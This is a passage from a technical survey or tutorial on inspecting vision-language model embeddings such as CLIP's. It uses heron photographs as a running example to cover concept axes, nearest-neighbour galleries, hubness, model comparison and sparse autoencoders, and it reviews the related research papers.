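For example, two heron photographs might have embeddings (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), and two duck photographs (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The averages are (0.7, 0, 0.7) for herons and (0, 0.7, 0.7) for ducks. Subtracting the duck average from the heron average gives the axis direction, (0.7, −0.7, 0), which has length 0.99. Measured along this axis from the midpoint of the averages, (0.35, 0.35, 0.7), the heron average is at 0.49 and the duck average at −0.49. A new photograph at (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) has position (0.25 × 0.7 − 0.13 × 0.7)/0.99 = 0.08, slightly on the heron side. The modality gap does not affect the calculation because all the examples are photographs.

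### From pairs of words to groups of examples

Heimerl and Gleicher (2018), in *Interactive Analysis of Word Vector Embeddings*, reviewed 111 papers and found that researchers often placed words on a line between two opposites, such as "happy" and "sad". They built a tool that lets the user pick the two words and projects a list of other words onto the difference between their vectors. The tool plots two such axes as a scatterplot, which can show the same concept in two embeddings.

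Heimerl and Gleicher placed 483 animals on an axis from "food" to "pet" in two embeddings, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on English texts from before 1700. Fish and chicken were near "food" in both. Rabbit was unusually close to "pet" in the Wikipedia embedding. They suggest this is because people once mostly ate rabbits and now often keep them as pets.

A second example shows how much such an axis depends on its two end words. They trained five embeddings on the same text with the same settings, and placed 21 family words on an axis from "uncle" to "aunt". In one embedding, the male words lay near "uncle" and the female words near "aunt", as expected. In another, the positions barely correlated with those in the first. The likely cause was "aunt", which shared none of its nearest neighbours in the faulty embedding with those in the other four. Subtracting "sister" from "aunt" and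 adding "brother" gave "exciseable" in the faulty embedding and "uncle" in the others.

Averaging several examples at each end makes the axis less dependent on any one of them. *Latent Space Cartography* (Liu, Jun and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that does this. The user collects examples of two opposing concepts, from existing labels or by selecting points on a map, and the program draws the horizontal axis between the averages of the two groups. The vertical axis shows the direction of greatest remaining variation, at right angles to the horizontal axis in the original space, so that the plot doesn't distort angles.

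The tool shows uncertainty in two ways. It outlines each group on the plot, along with the lines joining individual examples across the groups, so the user can see how far these stray from the average direction. It then measures their agreement in the original space. For each pair of opposing examples, such as "king" and "queen", it takes the difference between the embeddings, computes the cosines between these differences, and compares them with cosines for random pairs. The gap is expressed as Cohen's d:

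d = (average for the concept's pairs − average for random pairs) / pooled standard deviation

If the averages are 0.45 and 0 and the standard deviation is 0.15, d is 3. Cosines tend to be smaller in higher dimensions, so dividing by the standard deviation allows comparisons between embeddings with different numbers of dimensions. For pairs of verb forms such as "dance" and "dancing", d was lower with 50 dimensions than with 100 or 300. Accuracy on a standard word-analogy test was also lowest with 50 dimensions, at 53 per cent, compared with 78 per cent with 100 and 79 per cent with 300.

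If the concept's pairs reuse examples, the random pairs should reuse them equally often. This is because two differences that share an example, such as heron 1 minus duck 1 and heron 1 minus duck 2, have a cosine of about 0.5 even if all the embeddings are random.

Liu, Jun and colleagues applied the tool to an earlier study of ovarian cancer by Way and Greene, who had trained a network to compress each patient's gene activity into a short vector. To compare two subtypes of the cancer, Way and Greene subtracted one subtype's average vector from the other's, then looked for relevant genes using only the largest number in the result. But the individual numbers in such a vector are arbitrary, because rotating the space changes them without changing any distance between patients. For example, a 45-degree rotation can turn the difference (1, 1), which is split evenly between two numbers, into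 (1.41, 0), which is entirely in the first.

Liu, Jun and colleagues used the whole difference as an axis. Two of the subtypes, differentiated and proliferative, separated well along it, and the tool listed the genes whose activity differed most between its ends. These lists shared few genes with the earlier ones, and several shared none. They pointed to other biological pathways that might matter in the disease. Way and Greene agreed that the new method was correct, but nobody tested the pathways in the laboratory. The plot also used the same patients who had defined the axis, which guarantees some separation between the groups.

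On an axis built from pairs such as "king" and "queen", the 10,000 most common words mostly fell towards the male end, which Liu, Jun and colleagues took as a sign of bias in the training text. The order of the words supports a claim about bias, since "pink" was near the female end and "director" and "mayor" were near the male end. The overall shift towards the male end is weaker evidence, because the midpoint between two groups of family words isn't necessarily neutral for words in general.

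### When scaling hides small differences

*ModalChorus* stretches each axis to fit the sample. For one concept A and an axis of length l, it places a photograph at

μ = l × (similarity − lowest similarity) / (highest similarity − lowest similarity)

Suppose three photographs have cosines of 0.241, 0.243 and 0.246 with "heron". Their positions on an axis of length 1 are 0, 0.4 and 1, the same as for cosines of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The photographs always span the whole axis, even when the model barely distinguishes them. Positions also depend on the rest of the sample. If the cosines run from 0.20 to 0.30, the photograph with a cosine of 0.30 is at 1, but adding a photograph with a cosine of 0.40 moves the 0.30 photograph to 0.5.

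For an axis between two concepts, the paper prints

position = l × [0.5 + (μA − μB)/(μA + μB)]

With scaled values of 0.8 and 0.2, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 axis lengths, which is past the end of the axis. Its results range from −0.5 to 1.5, and any photograph with one value more than three times the other falls outside the axis. Halving the ratio fixes this and puts the example photograph at 0.8. The corrected formula simplifies to l × μA/(μA + μB).

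The corrected version can still mislead. Scaled values of 0.04 and 0.01 also give 0.8, so a photograph that resembles neither concept can look like a clear example of A. The photograph least similar to B is placed at A's end, however little it resembles A, unless it is also the least similar to A, in which case the formula divides 0 by 0. The program also stretches A and B separately, so a spread of 0.01 in one set of cosines counts as much as a spread of 0.10 in the other. Plotting the difference between the two unscaled cosines avoids all these problems. If a tool stretches the axis, printing the actual cosines at both ends shows the viewer how small the range is.

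### Two linked axes and entanglement

*ModalChorus* can draw two axes and join each image's position on one to its position on the other with a curve. The curves form a bundle when images that score high on one axis also score high on the other, as with "Monet" and "bridge" in the paper's example of generated paintings. In a scatterplot of the two scores, the same pattern appears as a diagonal band.

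The pattern may arise because the model entangles the two concepts or because they occur together in the sample. Suppose the birdwatcher's sample has 40 herons on water, 10 herons on grass, 10 other birds on water and 40 other birds on grass. Being a heron and being on water then have a correlation of 0.6, so even a model that represented the two independently would produce correlated axes.

Choosing 10 photographs of each kind removes this correlation. Suppose that the average cosines with "a heron" in the balanced set are

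| | On water | On grass |
|---|---|---|
| Herons | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Other birds | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Being a heron raises the cosine by 0.04, and being on water raises it by 0.03. The entanglement is therefore real, since the "heron" axis responds to water three-quarters as strongly as to herons. In the unbalanced collection, the same four averages would have given a gap of 0.058 between herons and other birds, because most of its herons were on water. If water had made no difference within either row, the link between the axes would have come from the sample alone.

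Balancing removes only the correlations that someone thought to balance, so the heron photographs might still all come from one camera. Some photographs may also have higher cosines with every text, which makes scores on any two one-text axes rise together. To check for this, the birdwatcher can compare the cosines for "a heron" with those for an unrelated text such as "a bicycle". If they rise together, the birdwatcher can subtract the bicycle cosines or use an opposing pair of texts.

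For an axis built from examples, the groups themselves need balancing, as in the earlier check on beards and neckties.

### Starting from the model's own dimensions

*DRAVA* (Wang, L'Yi and Gehlenborg, 2023) works in the opposite direction, starting with axes that a network has learned without labels. The user then works out which human concept, if any, each axis represents. The network compresses each image into a short vector (20 numbers per image for a collection of celebrity photographs) and learns to reconstruct the image from it. A penalty during training encourages each number to represent an independent property.

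The network generates a row of images in which only one number changes, to show what that number represents. For one number, the generated faces turned from side to side, so it appeared to represent the angle of the head. But when Wang and colleagues sorted real photographs by that number, they found that it mixed the angle of the head with whether something, such as a dark shadow or a flower, covered part of the face, which the generated images did not show. Anyone using a concept axis can make the same check by looking at the items near both ends and in the middle.

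Drava also lets the user correct an axis. It sorts the items into groups along the axis, 21 by default, and the user can merge or split groups and drag misplaced items into the right ones. A local update applies each correction to items with very similar vectors. A global update trains a small classifier, called a concept adaptor, to predict the user's groups from the network's internal features, and then regroups all the items. Neither update changes the original network.

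In a test on simple shapes, one number seemed to represent size, but one end of the axis contained only squares, probably because a square covers more pixels than a heart or an ellipse of the same nominal size. Sorting shapes into three sizes using this number alone was 62 per cent accurate, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Using another number to detect smiling faces was 70 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the highest accuracy on these same images, so accuracy would probably be slightly lower on new images.

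Corrections raised the accuracy for size, smiling and hair fringes, and the concept adaptor generally did better than the same classifier trained from scratch on a few labels. However, the corrections came from a simulated user who was always right. This user corrected 1, 2 or 5 per cent of the items in each of 15 rounds, and the adaptor's advantage shrank as the number of corrections grew.

Five specialists in computer vision, genomics and pathology tried Drava after a tutorial and gave their opinions. All five said it helped them interpret and refine the dimensions, but some dimensions remained hard to interpret. One felt "safer and in control" when corrections didn't change the underlying model. Wang and colleagues caution against generalizing from this small, hand-picked group. Drava has had no formal user study, and nobody has measured whether people find more real mismatches with it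 than without it.

One of their own examples shows how easily people can be too reassured by a plot of two axes. They suspected that dark skin and dark backgrounds went together in the celebrity photographs, so they plotted one against the other. They found light-skinned people against dark backgrounds and dark-skinned people against light ones, and concluded that their suspicion was wrong. These exceptions rule out a perfect correlation, but there would still be plenty of them at a correlation of 0.6, as with the ten herons on grass. Faces in shadow also scored as dark-skinned on the skin axis, so counts from labelled photographs would be better evidence.

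### Testing the direction on new items

Examples used to build an axis nearly always separate along it. If 40 random vectors of length 1 in 768 dimensions are split arbitrarily into two groups of 20, one group lies around 0.16 and the other around −0.16 on the axis between their averages, with a standard deviation of only 0.04 in each. The groups separate because each vector is included in its own group's average, which shifts that average towards it. New random vectors would all lie around 0. An axis therefore needs to be tested on labelled items that weren't used to build it, preferably from another source, such as a different photographer.

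For a concept that varies by degree, such as age, the usual score is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order on the axis with the true order:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ(difference in rank)² / [n(n² − 1)]

If an axis puts five people in the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, four of them are one place out, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A perfect order gives 1, and random orders average 0.

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, used this score to test seven image encoders, three of them versions of CLIP. They fitted an axis to some labelled images and scored it on others. For comparison, they also fitted an axis to an untrained copy of each encoder, trained a small network that could follow curved patterns in the embeddings, and retrained the whole encoder for the task. The table gives some averages across the seven encoders.

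| Property | Untrained encoder | Axis | Curved patterns allowed | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Number of people in a crowd | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Image quality rating | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Head nodding up or down | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Head turning left or right | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Head tilting to one side | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

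A straight axis captures nearly all the available information about age and crowd size. For head turning, the embeddings contain more information than a straight axis can capture, so a poor axis doesn't prove that the concept is missing. Tilt is hard to recover with or without a straight axis, although the retrained encoders show that the images contain the information.

The averages hide large differences between encoders. The three CLIP models scored between 0.86 and 0.92 for nodding, but only 0.02 to 0.09 for tilting. DINOv2, which was trained on images without text, scored 0.51 for tilting. For turning, it scored 0.80, compared with 0.44 for the best CLIP model. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that a property's score depends on how much it varies in the training data. Captions may also contribute to CLIP's low tilting scores, since they rarely mention how far a head is tilted.

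A good axis may not need many labels. For age, about 1,000 labelled images out of more than 11,000 gave 95 per cent of the improvement over the untrained encoder. Sometimes two extreme examples were enough, such as a child and an elderly person. But two photographs also differ in lighting, clothing and background, and the axis includes all of these differences, so the held-out test is even more important when an axis is built from two examples.

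### Rewording, random controls and repeated fits

An axis built from text should give a similar order when the wording changes. The birdwatcher can replace "a heron" and "a duck" with "a photo of a heron" and "a photo of a duck", then try a description such as "a tall grey wading bird", and compute the rank correlation between the resulting orders. If two reasonable wordings order the photographs differently, a photograph's position depends more on the phrase than on how the model represents herons. Photographs that switch sides when the wording changes are poor evidence of a mismatch.

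Random directions show what score to expect by chance. For an axis built from examples, the birdwatcher can shuffle the labels as in the test for clusters, build a new axis from each shuffled set, and score it on the same held-out items. For a text axis, the birdwatcher can build the random directions from pairs of unrelated texts. Liu, Bremer and colleagues built a related test into their tool, which calculates the equivalent of a p-value for an apparent relationship between words. However, beating chance is a low standard. Even untrained encoders reached 0.44 for image quality in the table above, presumably because simple features such as sharpness survive in a network with random weights.

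The direction can also change with the choice of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied directions that separate a fixed set of concept examples from N randomly chosen ones. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the direction falls as 1/N, and confirmed this on images, text, tables and multi-modal data. The result holds whether the direction comes from a trained classifier or from the difference between the averages of the two sets.

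When the axis is a difference between averages, the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose the random photographs have a total variance of 0.5 and the two averages are 0.4 apart. With 50 random photographs, their average is typically off by √(0.5/50) = 0.1, which turns the axis by about 14 degrees. With 5,000, the error is 0.01 and the axis turns by about 1.4 degrees. Random photographs are easy to collect, so this source of instability is easy to reduce. But adding more of them does not reduce the error from having only 50 heron photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau leave that error out of their analysis because they treat the concept examples as fixed.

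Splitting the examples in half and building an axis from each half tests both sources of error at once. *From Stories to Features* (2026) did this for 1,036 concepts inside three language models, and each half had 500 stories for each end of an axis. In one model, the directions for "warmth versus coldness" and "empathy versus indifference" had a cosine of 0.943, so they were 19 degrees apart. But for every concept in all three models, the distance to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the estimated error in the direction. The warmth and empathy directions were therefore distinct, though they would put most texts in a similar order. With only a few dozen examples at each end, the error could easily exceed the difference between two concepts this close.

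A direction can be stable and still represent the wrong thing. If every heron example has water behind it, both halves of the examples will give the same mixture of heron and water, and that direction will also appear to work on held-out photographs from the same lake. Only examples balanced for background, or photographs from elsewhere, would expose the problem. *ICON decomposition* cites evidence that measures of how much a model relies on a concept can shift substantially with the dataset used to test them, so an axis that works on one collection needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

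## Inspecting nearest-neighbour galleries

A gallery of nearest neighbours can reveal similarities that the birdwatcher had not thought to test with a concept axis. To build one, the program computes the cosine similarity between the query's embedding and every other embedding, then displays the k items with the highest values, where k is often ten to fifty. The query can be a photograph or text.

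A gallery should show an item's neighbours in the original embedding space, because Lause and colleagues found that most of its neighbours on a t-SNE or UMAP map can be false. Each photograph should also have its cosine similarity to the query printed beside it, because a gallery of the ten nearest photographs will show ten even if nothing in the collection resembles the query.

### Reading a gallery

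Suppose the query image shows a heron standing in reeds at the edge of a lake. Seven of its ten nearest neighbours show herons and nine show water, so the model may be grouping herons or lakes. The birdwatcher can find out which in three steps.

1. List everything that most of the neighbours share, such as the species, the water, the grey light and the side view. Compare each with its frequency in the whole collection. If 80 per cent of all the photographs show water, nine out of ten is unremarkable.
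2. Name the intended concept and its rivals. Common rivals are background, colour and photographic style.
3. Query with photographs that separate the concept from a rival, such as herons on grass and ducks in reeds. If there are none, paste a heron onto another background, though the edges of the cut-out may affect the embedding too.

Suppose five images of herons on grass have, on average, three herons and six grassy scenes among their ten nearest neighbours. If herons make up 10 per cent of the collection and grassy scenes 20 per cent, both are three times as common in the galleries as in the collection. The bird and the background therefore both matter, even though grass appears to dominate the galleries.

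### How often people's explanations hold

Skipping the third step is risky because people often misjudge what a group of images shows about a model. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) using slice discovery algorithms, which sort a model's errors into groups of similar images. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs, many showing an object, such as a giraffe or a train, that a model had failed to detect. For each group, the students described the kind of photograph on which they thought the model did worse.

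The researchers then looked for up to 40 photographs that matched each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses, and 70 of the 136 (51 per cent) were correct. The rate was 73 per cent for groups from an algorithm called Domino, 49 per cent for groups from PlaneSpot and 35 per cent for random errors. Only Domino was significantly better than random errors.

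Groups that were easy to summarize did not lead to better hypotheses. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the student's description, 60 per cent of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61 per cent for all the groups from the two algorithms. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the algorithms' groups.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms select for errors. Twenty missed giraffes may all be standing behind fences, but the group leaves out the fenced giraffes that the model detected. A neighbour gallery is similarly selective because it contains only items close to the query. If every photograph in it shows reeds, the birdwatcher still hasn't seen any photographs with reeds that the model places far away.

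One remedy is to retrieve counter-examples. Slyman, Kahng and Lee (2023), in *VLSlice*, asked 22 people with training in AI to find groups of photographs that CLIP associated unusually strongly or weakly with a phrase such as "a photo of a CEO". Each photograph's score was its percentile for that phrase minus its percentile for a neutral phrase. For example, a photograph at the 90th percentile for "a photo of a CEO" and the 40th for "a photo of a person" scores +0.5. Some participants had only a list sorted by this score. The others used VLSlice, which clusters the photographs and can retrieve "counterfactual" clusters, which look similar to the user's group but have average scores of the opposite sign.

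Participants collected about 85 more photographs per task with VLSlice than with the list, and the VLSlice groups were more coherent. In the CEO task, when the researchers planted outliers in the groups, annotators detected them with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.59 for VLSlice and 0.42 for the list. In a similar task about "nice" houses, the scores were 0.46 and 0.20. Yet participants felt almost equally confident with either tool, at 5.7 and 5.5 on a seven-point scale.

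Many participants who used the list labelled a group "formal wear" when it contained only men in suits. One VLSlice user began with the same mistake, but after looking at the counterfactual clusters he renamed the group and searched for women's formal wear separately. The birdwatcher can similarly look for photographs that resemble the gallery but have a low cosine with "heron". Slyman and colleagues showed that counter-examples improve the groups, but they did not check whether participants' conclusions about CLIP were true.

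### When CLIP compares two photographs

A gallery can mislead even a careful reader if the underlying similarities are poor. CLIP's training never compares two images, so galleries that match photographs to a query photograph are less reliable. Suppose two heron photographs each have a cosine of 0.28 with the text "heron". Those two values alone allow the cosine between the photographs to be anything from 2 × 0.28² − 1 = −0.84 to 1. Only comparisons with thousands of other captions narrow this range.

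Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025), in *Cross the Gap*, measured the effect on a set of 25,000 photographs of dogs and cats. They first removed photographs until CLIP ranked every remaining dog above every cat for the text "a photo of a dog", and every cat above every dog for the cat text. They then used each dog photograph as a query. On average, 26.8 per cent of the first R results were cats, where R is the number of dogs to find. With about equal numbers of dogs and cats, a random order would give about 50 per cent. R is in the thousands, so a gallery of the top ten would probably contain a smaller share of cats.

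Next they tested whether CLIP would find similar photographs more accurately if the query were a text embedding. For each query photograph, they kept both encoders fixed and adjusted an invented word, a vector that matches no real word, until the text embedding of "a photo of" followed by that word was close to the photograph's own embedding. They then used this text embedding as the query. The table gives the mean average precision over 15 datasets. A score of 100 means that every relevant image comes before every irrelevant one.

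| Model | Photograph as query | Invented word as query |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 39.2 | 41.2 |
| CLIP, large | 52.0 | 55.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 47.3 | 49.5 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 60.4 | 63.6 |
| SigLIP | 55.5 | 58.3 |
| SLIP | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| SLIP, large | 36.7 | 37.1 |

The invented word improved the average for every model trained only to match images with text. It can't contain more information about the photograph than the photograph's own embedding, so the gain must come from comparing text with images, as in training. Two other results support this. SLIP, which is also trained to give two altered copies of the same image similar embeddings, gained almost nothing. And when Mistretta and colleagues used the same invented words to classify images by their class names, so that text was compared with text, CLIP's accuracy fell from 61.9 to 56.4 per cent.

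A gain of two or three points means that CLIP's image galleries are still useful but could be better. The effect also depends on the subject. All five models trained only on image-text matching improved on a set of bird photographs, but four of them got worse on satellite images. Fine-tuning CLIP at a high temperature closed the modality gap, which removed the advantage of the invented words. However, ordinary photograph queries on five datasets then scored 27.0, compared with 39.3 after fine-tuning at CLIP's usual temperature.

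Finding an invented word takes 150 rounds of optimization per photograph, which Mistretta and colleagues consider too computationally intensive for routine use. Using the class names takes less computation. If a heron's gallery is full of ducks, the birdwatcher can compare every photograph in it with the texts "heron" and "duck". If every photograph matches the correct name more closely, CLIP distinguishes the birds when it matches images to text, and the mismatch is limited to comparisons between photographs.

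### Which colour belongs to which object

Combinations of concepts cause problems mainly in matching images to text. As an earlier section described, CLIP can hardly tell "orange square and blue triangle" from "blue square and orange triangle" when it matches captions to an image, although the image and text embeddings both contain the information. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* showed that the information is present by using linear classifiers to name the colour of a given object in scenes with two objects. With eight colours, and on combinations of colour and object that were absent from training, the classifiers were 96 per cent accurate for images and 100 per cent for text, compared with 12 per cent for guessing.

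A harder test used images full of green spheres and red cubes, and half the images also contained one red sphere. The red sphere adds no new colour or shape, so only its combination of the two distinguishes these images from the rest. A linear classifier on the image embeddings detected the red sphere with over 80 per cent accuracy among up to 35 objects, while matching the images to captions did no better than chance.

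The image and text embeddings record these combinations in different directions. The weights of the image and text classifiers had a cosine similarity of only 0.20. The researchers then trained a single matrix to transform the text embeddings, using captions with swapped colours as wrong answers. Without changing either encoder, this raised the cosine similarity to 0.75 and the accuracy of choosing the right caption for new scenes from 58 to 95 per cent. The transformation slightly reduced accuracy at classifying pictures of single objects.

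A gallery for the text "a white heron and a grey duck" may therefore include many grey herons with white ducks, even though the image embeddings distinguish the two scenes. A photograph of the right scene might be a better query, but the experiments don't show this, because they used classifiers rather than cosine similarities between photographs. The birdwatcher can test this by querying with a few photographs of each combination.

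### Hubs

Some photographs appear in a great many galleries. Researchers call such an item a hub, and an item that is never among another item's neighbours an antihub. Both can be found from the k-occurrence of each item x, written Nₖ(x), which is the number of items that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Each item has k neighbours, so the counts always average k. If there are 600 photographs and k is 10, a misty lake that appears in 150 galleries has 15 times the average count. Its presence in a heron's gallery is therefore weak evidence that the model links it to herons in particular. The birdwatcher will see an antihub only when it is the query.

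*GICDM* (2026) gives two measures for a whole collection. The first is the average count of the top 1 per cent of items, divided by k. If the six most frequent of the 600 photographs appear in 90 galleries on average and k is 10, this measure is 9. The second is the share of items that are antihubs. Many studies report the skewness of the counts, which is 0 when the counts are symmetric around k and rises when a few items have very high counts. *scikit-hubness* (2019) describes free software for measuring and reducing hubs.

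Hubs arise because items near the centre of the data are closer than others to everything else, as *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) explains. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 helps, since no item can then lie at the centre itself. In one set of random vectors in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023), this reduced the skewness from 11.62 to 0.37. But an embedding can still point in a central direction. If m is the average of all the embeddings, the average cosine between x and the whole collection is

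average of (x · xⱼ) = x · m

CLIP's average cosine for photographs of everyday scenes is 0.48, so m has length 0.69. A photograph whose cosine with m is 0.85 has an average cosine of 0.59 with the collection, while one whose cosine with m is 0.55 has an average of 0.38. This gives the first photograph an advantage of 0.21 before its content is considered.

Multi-modal models have hubs too. *NeighborRetr* (2025) counted how often each image in a test set appeared among CLIP's top 15 results for text queries. Some images were hubs, and many seldom or never appeared. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) found the same pattern in several systems that search for videos by text. Texts can also be hubs. *MINER* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which a single text scored highly against many unrelated images. If such a text is among the birdwatcher's class names, it will score highly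 against many photographs it doesn't describe.

One way to correct for hubs is to subtract m from every embedding, which makes every item's average similarity to the collection 0. Another, which often works better for matching images with text, is to adjust each similarity for how similar the item is to its own neighbours. *MINER* uses a method of this kind called cross-domain similarity local scaling. In its standard form, the score is

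corrected score = 2 cos(q, x) − r(q) − r(x)

where r(x) is the average cosine between x and its k nearest neighbours on the query side, and r(q) is the same for the query on the gallery side. Suppose the text "heron" has a cosine of 0.30 with the misty lake and 0.28 with a heron photograph. If r is 0.29 for the lake and 0.22 for the heron, the scores are 0.31 and 0.34 (leaving out r(q), which is the same for both), and the heron moves ahead.

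Corrections can also do harm. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024) applied one to several models, including CLAP, which embeds sound and text. The correction reduced CLAP's skewness from 1.09 to 0.52, but with its neighbourhood size set to eight, precision fell for lists of fewer than eight neighbours. A hub can also be a reasonable neighbour, such as a very typical heron that appears in most herons' galleries. In addition, a corrected gallery no longer shows the similarities used by a search engine that relies on plain cosines. It is better to look for mismatches in the uncorrected gallery, print each item's k-occurrence, and apply the correction to see which neighbours change.

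### Comparing two models by their neighbours

Galleries can also show what changed between two models, or between two stages of training. Coordinates from different models aren't comparable, but lists of neighbours are. The Jaccard index divides the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a heron's ten nearest neighbours are six herons and four ducks before fine-tuning, and the same six herons and four new herons afterwards. The two lists share six photographs and contain 14 distinct photographs in total, so J is 6/14 = 0.43, which is lower than many people would expect for lists that share six of their ten photographs. Two random lists of ten from 599 photographs would share 0.17 photographs on average, for an index of about 0.01.

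The index measures how much the list changed but not whether it improved. It would also be 0.43 if ducks had replaced the four herons, so the birdwatcher needs to look at the photographs that joined and left. The overlap between lists from two training runs that differ only in their random seed is a useful baseline. When many photographs are almost equally similar to the query, tiny changes can replace most of the list.

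*embComp* (Heimerl, Kralj and colleagues, 2019) displays overlap for a whole collection. It draws a column for each neighbourhood size, divides the column by the number of shared neighbours, and colours each part by how many items fall in it. Clicking a part selects its items, so the user can go straight to those whose neighbours changed most. A second display shows the spread, which is the worst rank that an item's n nearest neighbours in one embedding have in the other. If a heron's three nearest neighbours in the old model rank 2nd, 5th and 40th in the new one, the spread is 40. A spread of 5 would mean that they had only changed places with others nearby.

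Heimerl and colleagues compared two embeddings of 5,402 visualization authors, both based on co-authorship. Many authors had 9 to 15 of their 15 nearest neighbours in common across the two embeddings, but some, who had very few publications, had two or fewer. One method placed these authors close to other poorly connected authors, while the other scattered them among unrelated people. The average overlap would have hidden this difference. Their tool can also treat a 2D map as the second embedding, which shows which items have lost their neighbours.

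*Embedding Comparator*, by Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan, also computes the overlap for every item. It shows the distribution of these scores and places each item's two neighbourhoods side by side, starting with the items whose neighbourhoods differ most or least. This layout makes it easier to see which neighbours an item gained or lost, while embComp gives more detail about how far they moved.

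### A gallery linked to a map and to explanations

*InfoCIR* (Dravilas, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) is a tool for composed image retrieval, in which the query is a photograph plus a change described in words, such as a photograph of a green apple with the text "a red apple". The search model turns the photograph into an invented word, much as in *Cross the Gap*, and combines it with the text. InfoCIR shows the nearest images in a gallery and highlights them on a UMAP map. It also shows which words in the query and which parts of an image contributed most to the similarity. When the user marks an image as the desired result, a language model suggests new wordings, and a chart shows how each would change the ranking.

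On an ordinary UMAP map of the CLIP embeddings, images clustered by artistic style instead of by subject. Dravilas and colleagues therefore filter the embeddings before projecting them, partly by moving each image's embedding towards the typical one for its class. This makes subjects easier to find, but separate clusters on the resulting map are not evidence that CLIP separates the classes. The filtering also hides the influence of style, a mismatch that someone inspecting CLIP might want to find. The gallery uses the unfiltered embeddings, so it is the better evidence when it disagrees with the map.

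Eight master's students tested the system by searching for a cartoon-like porcupine and a cartoon-like Boston terrier, starting from realistic photographs. They had five minutes to get the target into the top three results. Three of the eight succeeded with only the search box and gallery, and seven succeeded with all the views. The average time fell from 277 to 133 seconds, counting failures as 300 seconds, and the average number of queries from 7.4 to 3.3.

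The design may exaggerate the benefit because both groups used the basic version first, so everyone had already practised when they reached the full one. Only the order of the tasks differed between the groups. Five of the eight participants chose the suggested wordings as the most helpful feature. Participants said the map helped them understand how the system groups images, but they could not use it quickly. One said the display of common labels had prompted them to change "small black and white dog" to "Boston Terrier". The study therefore supports InfoCIR as a way to find a better query, but it did not test whether people could correctly explain why the original query had failed.

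## Comparing concepts without a map

A gallery shows the nearest neighbours of one query, and an axis shows one concept or one pair of concepts. Two other approaches compare many concepts at once without relying on map positions. A sparse autoencoder extracts thousands of directions from the embeddings, and people then work out what each one means. Abstraction alignment starts from a hierarchy of concepts that people have already written and measures how well the model's uncertainty fits it.

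### How a sparse autoencoder works

An embedding mixes many properties, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as the embedding has dimensions, and processes each embedding in three steps.

1. It multiplies the embedding by a matrix of learned weights and adds a learned constant to each result. This gives one score for every direction in the dictionary.
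2. It keeps the highest scores, perhaps 20 out of 4,096, and sets the rest to 0. The scores that remain are the activations.
3. It multiplies each activation by its direction and adds up the results, which should come close to the original embedding.

Training adjusts the weights and directions to reduce the squared difference between the original embedding and the reconstruction. Because only a few directions can be active at once, each tends to represent something specific. Researchers call these directions concepts, but training doesn't use human concepts as a reference, so a learned concept may not match one a user would state.

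The same embeddings can also have several equally accurate dictionaries. For example, the heron photograph is at (0.8, 0, 0.6) and the word "heron" is at (0.8, 0, −0.6). One dictionary for these two embeddings and those of the duck photograph and the word "duck" has the directions "heron" (1, 0, 0), "duck" (0, 1, 0), "photograph" (0, 0, 1) and "text" (0, 0, −1). The heron photograph is then 0.8 × "heron" + 0.6 × "photograph", and the word "heron" is 0.8 × "heron" + 0.6 × "text". A second dictionary uses the four embeddings themselves as directions, so each item is 1 × its own direction.

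Both dictionaries reconstruct everything perfectly, but the photograph and the word share the concept "heron" in the first and share no concept in the second. If the autoencoder may use only one direction per item, only the second dictionary can still reconstruct everything perfectly.

### Which learned concepts are stable

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, using 600,000 embeddings from COCO. They used BatchTopK autoencoders, which limit the number of activations per batch instead of per item, so a complicated photograph can use more directions than a simple one.

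To test stability, they trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP2 embeddings with different random seeds. They paired each of the 4,096 directions in one dictionary with a direction in another to maximise total cosine similarity. The average similarity across pairs was only 0.16, but it rose to 0.92 when they compared only the top 512 concepts from each run, which accounted for about 99 per cent of all activation. The remaining concepts therefore probably averaged about 0.05, which means few of them can have reappeared from run to run.

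The stable concepts were common ones, such as "red" and "two women". Many unstable ones, such as "yaks", also made sense to people but were too rare to affect the reconstruction much. A birdwatcher with a few herons among thousands of photographs may therefore find a heron concept in one dictionary and not in the next. A missing heron concept isn't evidence that the embeddings fail to distinguish herons. A classifier trained on labelled photographs can test that directly.

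Papadimitriou and colleagues also varied the mix of training data, from five images per text to five texts per image. The number of image and text concepts changed with the mix, but the most active concepts stayed much the same. The experiment didn't vary the subject matter, so a dictionary trained on everyday scenes may still lack distinctions between species.

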